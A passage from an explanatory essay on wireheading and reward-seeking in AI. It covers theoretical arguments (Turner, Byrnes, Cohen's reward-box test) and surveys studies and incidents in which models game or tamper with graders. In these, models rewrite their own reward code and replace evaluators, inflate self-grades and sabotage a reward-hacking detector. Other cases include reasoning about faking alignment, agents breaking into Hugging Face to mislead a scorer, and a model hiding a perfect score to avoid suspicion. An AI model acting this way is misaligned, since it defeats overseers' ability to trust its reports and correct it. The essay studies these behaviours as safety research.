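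Turner also rejected two common arguments for the opposite view. The first relies on theorems that certain learning methods end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but these hold only if the learner explores everything. If the theorems applied to people, Turner pointed out, people's learning would lead them to cross the world to take cocaine. The second argument is that training selects systems with high scores, so it must make them want high scores. But evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, and hardly any animal cares about that. If the goal in a training game is always the only red object, training selects for liking red just as strongly as for wanting high scores.

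Turner thinks people refuse to wirehead because they have learned to care about particular things, such as their dogs, and can see that a wirehead would not care about them. Hibbard had explained his refusal of methamphetamine in much the same way. He took it as a hint about what to build, while Turner used people's refusals to predict what training will produce.

But Turner's own pizza example suggests that people want some things largely for the pleasure they give. By his definition, a reward optimizer reliably chooses reward without the pizza over pizza without the reward. He guesses in a footnote that most people would prefer the pleasure without the pizza to the pizza without the pleasure. He adds that pleasure and reward may not be the same thing, and someone who feels this way about pizza may not feel the same about their friends.

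Some critics say Turner's argument covers too few systems. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner mainly discussed methods such as PPO, which adjust a network directly. He accepted that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubted that anyone would train a system like it.

Part of this disagreement is about words. A training algorithm can be designed to raise reward while the network it produces pursues something else. Leo Gao, another AI researcher, tried to separate the meanings of "wireheading" in 2022 and made the related point that an agent can change its reward function without changing its final goal, because the reward function may never have been its goal.

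*What Broke & Why* (2026), a text on training language models, has an example that fits both descriptions. A model gets problems too hard for it, but earns some reward for putting its answer in a box. Its format score climbs to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero. The text describes the model as chasing the reward within its reach. Turner could reply that training made the model box more answers because boxing earned reward. The two scores don't show whether the model has any idea of reward.

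### A planner that has never tried the wire

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Byrnes, 2021) argues that even an agent that plans ahead need not plan for reward. Steven Byrnes studies how an AI would behave if it learned the way he thinks the brain does. He pictures an agent that plans how to get what it desires, and a simple-minded "demon" that keeps editing those desires. The demon knows nothing about the world, but it compares each reward with what the agent's desires had predicted. If the agent rated an outcome at 10 points and the reward was −5, the demon lowers the rating of whatever the agent was thinking about.

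Over time, the demon's edits push the whole system towards higher reward. But the agent wants only the things the demon has made desirable so far, such as candy or the company of friends. It judges its plans by those desires, not by the reward it will receive.

In Byrnes's account, the brain learns to want something new only when a reward comes as a surprise, so a desire that already predicts the reward tends to stay. He calls this "Finders Keepers". Suppose a child learns that eating candy is rewarding, and years later learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. She believes this, but the candy already predicted the reward, so it comes as no surprise and she doesn't start to want the signals.

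Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, the desire for more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, the desire for reward and nothing else. He thinks almost everybody has the weak drive but almost nobody has the strong one. In 2021 he concluded that a robot with a reward button on a remote control might or might not try to grab the remote.

Byrnes has also used himself as an example. He has never taken cocaine, and though he is sure it would give him very intense feelings, he feels more or less neutral about taking it, because reading about a drug changes a person's desires far less than taking it does. Someone can therefore foresee that a drug would take over his desires, and avoid it because of the desires he has now. In *Self-dialogue* (2025), Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". A person who doesn't want to become addicted to nicotine never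 smokes a first cigarette, so he never has the experience that would change his desires.

This fits the case of Owen Jennison, who would never have chosen the droud but was helpless once connected to it. The same learner can refuse it for life or become hooked within a day, depending on whether he ever has a first dose.

Byrnes wrote *Self-dialogue* as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist when he was unsure which he was. The pessimist describes a machine that gives you a cookie whenever there is a wispy cloud overhead. You don't come to love clouds, and if you could take the cookies out of the machine yourself, you would. The optimist answers with a case in which someone behind a one-way mirror secretly uses an implant to stimulate your reward system whenever you look at a wispy cloud. You come to enjoy looking at clouds. If that person then tells you about the implant, you won't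 immediately stop enjoying the clouds or necessarily want to seize the controls.

The two eventually agree on why the stories differ. You see and hold the cookie just before the reward, so the cookie gets most of the credit. With the hidden implant, the last thing you notice before the reward is the cloud. An agent that can watch its trainer press a reward button is like the person with the cookie, and will probably want control of the button.

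Byrnes describes how to create such an agent in *Reward button alignment* (2025), though he considers it a terrible plan. The trainer has to press the button a few times while the agent watches, not just tell the agent about it, much as a person has to taste one excellent restaurant meal before planning how to go back. After that, the agent will work hard for each press until it finds a way to seize the button or force people to press it. It would then have a reason to get rid of anyone who might interfere. The agent wants the button pressed, not the reward itself, but that would make it little safer for the trainer.

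### The number on the box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a more definite forecast in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They argue that an advanced agent can never tell from its observations whether its reward represents something in the world or is itself the goal. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains this with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, so nobody has to define what makes the world good.

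The agent still has to work out whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees, because everything it has observed fits both theories. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and his co-authors explain that the agent can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the box theory. From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

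A small calculation shows how little suspicion the agent needs before this test is worth making. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a step, and the test costs one step's reward. If the camera theory is true, a paper with a 1 on it will earn the agent an extra 0.4 on every later step. Let p be the probability it gives to that theory, and N the number of steps left after the test. The test is worth making if

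p × 0.4 × N > 0.6, which means p > 1.5/N.

With a thousand steps left, a probability of 0.15 per cent is enough to make the test worthwhile. The test is never worthwhile with only one step left, which is why Cohen and colleagues discuss "myopia", or caring only about the near future, as a possible remedy.

After the test, the agent would have the same reason to defend its supply of reward as Ring and Orseau's agent. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the researchers conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

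The conclusion rests on six assumptions, which Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends one by one. He also estimates the odds that each assumption fails for at least a certain share of very advanced agents, deliberately erring on the hopeful side:

| Assumption | Who rejects it, or what escapes it | Cohen's odds that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms theories about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person | Turner, as Cohen reads him: an agent that isn't after reward won't ask where reward comes from | 10%, for at least 5% of agents |
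| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally | Agents that assume the worst about what they don't know, or that stay close to human behaviour | 40%, for at least 40% of agents |
| It has no strong bias against the theory that its reward is the physical signal | A program that has only ever seen chessboards | 25%, for at least 35% of agents |
| It can test the two theories cheaply | Agents that care only about the near future or have stopped learning | 30%, for at least 30% of agents |
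| If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough options can probably do it | An agent sealed in a box with its operator until the task ends | 15%, for at least 10% of agents |
| It can beat a weaker player at any game it is possible to win | Anyone who thinks AI will never become that capable | 5%, for at least 1% of agents |

Turner and Byrnes disagree with Cohen about how a new theory affects what the agent does. Cohen's agent chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward, so learning that its reward comes from the camera changes its plans at once. Byrnes's agent can learn the same fact and still want candy. One reader made this objection with the example of a monk, who can work out that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still decline them because they would change what he cares about. The monk can form the theory, but he doesn't choose his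 actions by how rewarding they will be.

Cohen answers that a very capable agent must be trying to get reward. He imagines dropping it into one unfamiliar video game after another and letting it play each game fifty times. To do well, it has to find out quickly what produces reward and then do that. Once it has learned this strategy, he argues, it will consider using it elsewhere and discover that it works there too. His argument is convincing for the games, but people also work out what raises the score in a new game, and few of them then approach the rest of their lives that way. The example shows that a capable agent needs to be able to pursue reward deliberately, but whether it would do so everywhere depends on what other goals it has learned.

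### Whether people learn as machines do

Cohen argues that people don't learn by reward alone, so they aren't a counterexample. People feel attracted to others before anyone has touched them romantically, so past reward can't have taught them the desire. He suspects that evolution also gave people instincts against taking shortcuts to reward. Someone who is full could keep chewing food and spitting it out for the taste, but most people find the idea disgusting and pointless. And if evolution built some goals directly into the brain, people don't learn about those goals from a signal, so there is no signal to fake.

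If Cohen is right, people inherited part of their reluctance from their ancestors, like the later inhabitants of Niven's Known Space. Turner had argued that genes can hardly specify a fear of death, because the place where the idea of death forms in each person's brain isn't fixed in advance. Cohen replies that genes evidently specify sexual attraction despite the same apparent difficulty.

*Two notions of a goal* gives instinct a much smaller role, arguing that people learn their goals from feedback, with a few exceptions such as suckling. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from*, treat the origin of an animal's reward function as an open problem. Humans evolved without electrodes or refined cocaine, so any inherited resistance must be fairly general. It may contribute to people's reluctance, but nobody has measured how much.

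Byrnes thinks people also differ from machines because some human rewards depend on what a person is thinking. Someone can feel ashamed of a plan before acting on it, or proud of having meant well. *Reward Function Design* calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an outsider could observe, such as an agent's actions and their results. If shame keeps people away from the wire, as Silverberg's account of science fiction's contempt for idleness might suggest, a machine that gets only behaviorist rewards has no equivalent. Byrnes finished *Self-dialogue* believing that such rewards would lead a brain-like AI to scheme, pretending to cooperate while looking for ways to escape control.

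Language models complicate both objections, because they don't learn by reward alone either. They first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes estimates that 99 per cent of the explanation for a language model doing something skilful is that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. A model could therefore pick up the human aversion to the wire by copying it. People's refusals would then be some evidence about the model, even if it learns from reward quite differently than people do. But human writing also describes addicts and machines that seize their reward, and the model might copy them instead.

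### Before and after the first dose

Most people who refuse the wire have never tried it. That is a serious objection to calling their refusal wise, but a weaker one to Byrnes and Turner, who say that people can refuse because they have never tried it and so still have their old desires. It also limits what the refusals show about machines. They suggest that a learner can avoid the wire if it understands the danger before its first exposure, but a system early in training may understand very little. Turner therefore advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing the button would do, which he compares to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib.

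People who try strong drugs often continue, so their behavior is poor evidence that agents would refuse to wirehead. A reader of *Reward button alignment* was more hopeful. Addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, and the reader suggested that an AI that craved its button might likewise treat the craving as foreign to its other goals and try to remove it. Byrnes replied that addicts want to quit because they have many other innate drives, and that a trainer who wanted the button to work would first switch off the AI's competing drives.

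The human cases support Byrnes's view more than his reader's. Portenoy's patient wanted limits on her stimulator but couldn't keep to them. Louis Wu did give up the current for good, but he is a fictional character.

Even the weak drive that Byrnes attributes to almost everybody could cause trouble in a machine. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI that is partly motivated by reward to a hungry dog. The dog obeys as long as obeying looks like the best way to get food. If it is out of the trainer's sight, or somebody has spilled a bag of food nearby, hunger makes it less obedient. An AI doing research that people can't check is much like the dog out of the trainer's sight. So a machine could have no more wish than an ordinary person to spend its life on the wire, and still cheat when nobody is watching.

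### One cigarette or thousands of attempts

A person can turn down a cigarette and leave the room, but a system in training can't leave. It keeps getting similar tasks, and its behaviour varies randomly. Suppose it stumbles on a way to tamper with its reward once in every 10,000 attempts. Over 50,000 attempts, the chance of it happening at least once is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or more than 99 per cent. Tampering earns a high reward, which makes the system more likely to do it again. Deliberate incomplete exploration doesn't help much when the learner can't choose what it explores.

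Byrnes's pessimist adds that an agent can't guard its thoughts as easily as its actions. If a trainer rewards it for saying what it believes, it will sooner or later say something it only 95 per cent believes and get the same reward, and next time it may be 90 per cent. Eventually it learns to say whatever earns the reward, regardless of what it believes. The people who grade it also make mistakes, so it gets plenty of practice in telling good work from work that scores well, while someone who has never smoked gets no such practice with nicotine.

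One reply is that designers control which opportunities for tampering arise. If the system can't reach the score, 50,000 attempts will produce no tampering. That protection lasts only while the score stays out of reach, which it may not once the company deploys the system elsewhere.

Another reply comes from Turner's account of reinforcement. A robot that accidentally jams a scanner and gets a large reward will jam that scanner again, but it hasn't necessarily learned to want reward in general. This is a good answer for a robot with one job, but a weaker one for a system trained on thousands of different tasks, each with a grader that has its own flaws. Learning a separate trick for every grader is laborious, whereas working out what will score highly helps with all of them. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward in this way, though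 he noted that it would strengthen other motives for doing the tasks just as much.

### Models that already know about reward

Turner later withdrew one of his arguments. In 2022 he had asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. By 2025 he recognised that language models learn about reward from text before anyone starts rewarding them. They may also learn from that text that clever AIs always try to get reward, and may think of themselves as clever AIs. Training could then strengthen thoughts about reward that they already had.

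He still predicted that ordinary training would not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he specified what would prove him wrong. When the system could either get more reward or finish the task, but not both, it would have to choose the reward more than 70 per cent of the time and in varied settings. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. Finding an unintended way to do the task would not count.

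Motives of this kind are hard to detect. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may want reward, or it may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model that wants what its developers want behaves just like one that wants to please its grader, as long as the grader rewards the right things. Training then gives both high scores, so it can't weed out either.

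They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They deliberately leave open why the model cares. A warehouse worker may scan every parcel properly because he likes the pay, or because he wants to keep his job until he has copied the keys. Similarly, a model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect another goal. The difference matters once nobody is grading, because a model with another goal then has no reason to keep behaving well.

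To measure reward-seeking, the team trains two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. If both copies write code in the style their grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference and not just favoring one style. The team first tried the method on models it had trained to please a particular party, and the method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

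Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. In another test, a model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents had described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 per cent if they had described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

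Beliefs about the grader thus made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. The team expects the tendency to grow as companies train models longer with rewards and as the models understand their own situation better. Its reason is that working out what a grader rewards is useful in almost any task. The tests covered only coding and related tasks, and a model may follow its grader there but not in ordinary conversation.

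The results don't meet Turner's conditions, because the model broke its promise in order to finish the task, and nobody offered it a higher reward for leaving the task undone. But the results do count against expecting a trained model to resemble the monk, who settles on what he cares about and then protects it from being changed by further reward. During this training run, the model's honesty came to depend more on what it thought would score well.

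## Reward tampering in language models, 2024 to 2026

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. Other experimenters have given a model access to the grader itself, and some models have gained access to graders that nobody intended them to reach.

A model can cheat on a task without touching the grading, for example by copying an answer key. It can also change the grader or the grader's records, which is reward tampering. Or it can seek the reward signal for its own sake and neglect everything else, as Niven's wireheads do. The first two are acts, and you can usually find them in a full record of a run. The third is a motive that could lie behind either act, so evidence of cheating is not enough to establish it.

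### From flattery to rewriting the reward

In 2024 Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked whether small dishonesties in training would lead a model to tamper with its reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* they describe a series of tasks that a model could game, each more serious than the one before:

1. Agreeing with a user's political views earned a high reward.
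2. So did praising a user's work when the model had evidence that it was poor.
3. The model could alter a checklist so that unfinished work counted as done.
4. In a final test, which was not part of the training, the model could edit the code that calculated its own reward.

After training on the whole series, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In seven of those, it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Retraining the first model not to flatter users reduced tampering but did not eliminate it. Adding harmlessness training to the series did not prevent it.

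This was tampering in the strict sense, and the model had never been rewarded for it, whereas Eurisko's rule H59 spread because falsifying the records was rewarded. Something the model had learned from flattery and false checklists carried over to a new kind of cheating, which is some evidence against the idea that training teaches only separate tricks. But the model left its reward alone more than 99.8 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with an overriding desire for reward.

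### A model that marks its own work

Africa and Ting studied a simpler arrangement, in which the model doesn't need to edit any code because the grade it gives itself is its reward. They first prove a lemma about when an agent does best by manipulating its reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the lemma makes two assumptions:

- One action, available in every state, manipulates the measurement and brings an expected reward of 1.
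- No action that works on the task brings an expected reward above r, and r is less than 1.

The lemma states that manipulation is then worth more than any task action, for every discount factor γ from 0 up to but not including 1. The proof takes three lines:

1. Manipulating at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no plan can be worth more.
2. One task action followed by the best possible future is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ).
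3. The difference is at least 1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r = 1 − r, which is greater than 0.

If r is 0.6 and γ is 0.9, manipulation is worth 10, and any plan that begins with honest work is worth at most 9.6. Heavy discounting could keep the parcel robot described earlier at work, but it makes no difference here, because the agent loses no reward by manipulating and gains from it immediately.

The lemma identifies the best plan for an agent that maximises reward. It doesn't show that a trained network will find that plan or try to maximise reward. Africa and Ting expected manipulation to prevail in training under three conditions: the agent can influence how its reward is measured, it keeps that influence from round to round, and manipulation yields more reward than honest work for a sustained period.

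They tested this on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were to say whether a film review was positive or negative, to do single-digit arithmetic, and to summarise a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Does the model grade itself? | What determines its reward |
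|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure of accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | The outside measure, ignoring its own grade |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade models received the same instructions, including to grade themselves, so any extra inflation under Selfgrade must come from the link between grade and reward.

When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward (Selfgrade), the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, so more than half of it was present even when the grade did not affect the reward. On film reviews, inflation under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. The Honest models showed almost no inflation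 on reviews or arithmetic, and sometimes graded themselves too low.

Part of the 0.55 may reflect the limits of ROUGE, the outside measure for summaries, rather than overconfidence. ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score badly, and a model that grades it highly could be right. The comparison between Honest and Selfgrade avoids this problem because both used the same measure.

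Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades more on ambiguous tasks because they can expect less reward for honest work there, which makes a guaranteed top grade more attractive. The models may also have neglected the summaries simply because training no longer rewarded good ones. Under Selfgrade, the reward did not depend on the quality of the answer, so a model could give itself full marks whether its summary was good or bad. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades and still kept an accuracy of 0.75, so it did not have to give up accuracy to do so.

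This experiment comes closer than any other with language models to the scene in Owen Jennison's flat, with the reward signal at its maximum and the work undone. But the experimenters gave the model control of its reward signal, as Olds did for his rats. Their training method would make high grades more frequent whether or not the model understood what the grades were for.

### Models that rewrote their tests

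METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found models cheating on tasks it had designed to resist cheating. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is mostly about OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and METR compared the program's output with a known correct answer. o3 found the answer the scoring software had already computed and submitted that. It also disabled part of the timing, so its program seemed to take almost no time. The run therefore combined cheating on the task, by copying the answer, with tampering, by disabling the timer.

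In other runs, o3 tampered with the grader directly. It once redefined equality so that any comparison with the correct answer would succeed, and once replaced the evaluator with one that always reported a perfect score.

The rate of such behaviour varied widely between sets of tasks. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, one of METR's collections of tasks, and in about 30 per cent on another, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. The RE-Bench tasks let the model read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to get around and may have led the model to consider doing so. These tasks may also have been harder than those in HCAST.

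o3 could often recognise that it was cheating. After it had planned the trick with the known answer, METR asked ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also tried adding instructions to another task, with 20 runs for each version, and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

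| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

Each row has only 20 runs, so the differences between rows could be chance, but the table is still good evidence that o3's cheating on this task didn't come from misunderstanding what people wanted. METR's human testers had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. However, the testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and occasionally used them.

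METR notes that o3 received no reward in these tests; METR recorded the scores but never sent them to the model. Olds's first rat soon stopped pressing the lever once he cut the current, but o3 cheated even though the tests had never rewarded it. METR explains that cheating had been rewarded during training and that the model carried the behaviour over to similar tasks. This would also explain why o3, on a set of programming problems, often wrote code to read answers that it wrongly assumed METR had supplied.

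METR found these cases by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model search the records, and each method missed some that the other caught. *Countdown-Code* makes such cases easier to measure by using a small test environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical problem or manipulate the software that checks its answer. The researchers verify the mathematics separately, so they can tell whether a model with a passing score actually solved the problem.

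### What else a model learns when it cheats

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of how learning to cheat affects the rest of a model's behaviour. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Claude's training that they knew it could cheat on. One trick was to end a program early with an exit code that the testing software counted as success. In another version, they put the information about cheating in the prompt instead.

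At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. Rogero adds that further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

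One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It kept cheating, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers favour the explanation that a model learns from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission weakens the association.

If that is right, two models that cheat equally often may have learned quite different things, so the rate of cheating is weak evidence of motive. A model that sought only immediate reward would also have little reason for the sabotage, since damaging a detector doesn't raise its score on the current task. An agent that protects its future supply of reward, like Ring and Orseau's, might do it, but a model imitating a villain would too.

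*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeats both versions with open models, because outsiders have no access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks. It reports some of the same effect. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

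### More elaborate cheating in 2026

Most of the cases Rogero collects from the first half of 2026 involve finding an answer rather than changing a grade. While answering research questions from the BrowseComp benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. Anthropic recorded two successes and sixteen failures. The software company Cursor used another model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a set of programming problems. The reviewing model judged that Opus had looked up 63 per cent of its successful solutions.

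Models also cheat outside tests. The research organisation Transluce examined records of people programming with AI and found models exaggerating their success or weakening the checks on their work. It classed nearly 2 per cent of the sessions as severe cases.

It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, though one company's models were an exception in each, and a third in which they cheated less. These comparisons give little support to Yudkowsky's expectation that a more intelligent machine would refuse to wirehead, but they don't test that expectation directly because they mostly concern ordinary cheating.

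Models also differ in whether they admit to cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on tests of five models by Britain's AI Security Institute. All five cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked, whereas o3 had readily conceded that its plan went against the user's intention.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which a hundred AI agents worked on mathematical proofs with an automatic checker. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, making an unproved conjecture trivially true without changing its wording. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, and other agents found the fraudulent proofs there while looking for good technique. According to the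 technology site tbreak, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems before this, then cleared the remaining 34 in 27 minutes.

The checker ran as its designers had written it, so this was cheating on the task rather than reward tampering. Imitation explains why other agents copied the trick at least as well as a desire for reward does. About 24 per cent of the agents objected. Some audited the fake proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the practice.

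In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates of cheating for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
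| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Developers train all such models partly by reward, so the spread in cheating rates is strong evidence that this training does not make frequent cheating unavoidable. The rates for two of Google's models differ by more than 50 percentage points.

The figures don't show how many agents tampered with a grader, because Gray Swan also counts other behavior. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that it counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, which has little to do with wireheading, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

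### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records that included the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents seemed to care mainly about how the scorer worked. InternetUA instead describes them as looking for the answers to the test.

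Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible, which the test's designers hadn't intended. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They had already worked out what they needed to submit, but they believed a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for having got it in the wrong way. So they looked for ways to mislead the scorer or alter the record. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had.

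The investigators used AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
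| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to get information about the scorer in about 60 per cent of cases, and to get solutions or other agents' records in about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check this sorting in detail. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model.

An interest in the scorer fits Cohen's description of an advanced agent, which investigates where its reward comes from and then takes control of it. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. This fits less well, because an agent devoted to its own reward would have no reason to volunteer. Many of the volunteers, however, believed they had already disqualified themselves. One with plenty of time left agreed to end its run after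 reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another agent abandoned a similar experiment because the risk to its own score seemed too high.

The agents seem to have been working toward a passing score for themselves and, to some extent, for the group. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some situations, which could explain why they helped each other. Training may also have encouraged the cheating. Rogero argues that OpenAI kept training models for over two months while they were exploiting its internal systems, which reinforced that behavior.

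Most of the agents understood that the attack went beyond their task. A few declined to take particular steps on ethical grounds, and one refused to take part, but this rarely changed what the group did.

### Which cases resemble the addict

The main cases can be sorted by what the models did:

| Case | What the models did | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues | Rewrote the code for their own reward | Changing the grader |
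| Africa and Ting | Gave their own work top grades | Controlling the grade, as the experiment allowed |
| METR, o3 | Copied the correct answer | Cheating on the task |
| METR, o3 | Replaced the evaluator or disabled the timer | Changing the grader |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Made the testing software register success | Changing the grader |
| BrowseComp and Cursor | Looked up answers | Cheating on the task |
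| DeepMind's agents | Redefined the symbols in a theorem | Cheating on the task |
| The July incident | Tried to learn about the scorer and mislead it | Attempting to change the grader |
| Gray Swan | Cheated in various ways | Mixed |

None of these cases shows a model seeking the reward signal for its own sake. Africa and Ting's Llama neglected its summaries, but there is no sign that it knew what the grade did, whereas Niven's customers know what the wire does. Denison's model hid changes to its reward in a few cases, which suggests it knew what it was doing, but it nearly always left the code alone. The agents in the July incident had no supply of reward to enjoy, and they spent days working, sharing their discoveries and making plans.

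Language models also have little opportunity to receive continuous reward, as Niven's addicts do from an electric current. A model in training usually gets a single number as its reward after it finishes a task, and a model in ordinary use typically gets no reward at all.

Reward can also shape a model's behaviour even when the model isn't seeking reward. Rogero recounts how OpenAI trained a model with a scoring system meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The system happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then used such answers to train later models, and several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins unusually often.

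Cases where a model follows the grader over the user are better evidence of a motive. In one of Højmark's transcripts, a user asked the late version of o3 for an odd number. The model noticed information indicating that the grader rewarded even numbers, and explicitly set the user's request aside. Another transcript describes graders as the model's final priority, above the user's instructions. That is the closest any of these models comes to stating that it seeks the signal for its own sake, but the researchers picked these examples for their clarity. In tests designed to elicit this behaviour, the two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and aimed their final action at it in 39 to 42 per cent.

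Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and found that training it to cheat made it more responsive to what it believed about the grader. Changing those beliefs shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 86 points for the version trained to cheat. Cheating and attention to the grader therefore go together, at least in this model, although a single act of cheating is weak evidence of motive.

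What a model writes may not reveal why it acts, so researchers have also studied its internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it to score well. This is stronger evidence than a transcript, but it does not show that the model values reward for its own sake. It may consider the grader in order to achieve another goal, as a student may consider an examiner's preferences in order to get a degree.

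Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that simply craved reward would have taken the perfect score, but one that valued reward and expected an inspection might have done what Mythos did. So might a model that wanted to avoid trouble for some other reason.

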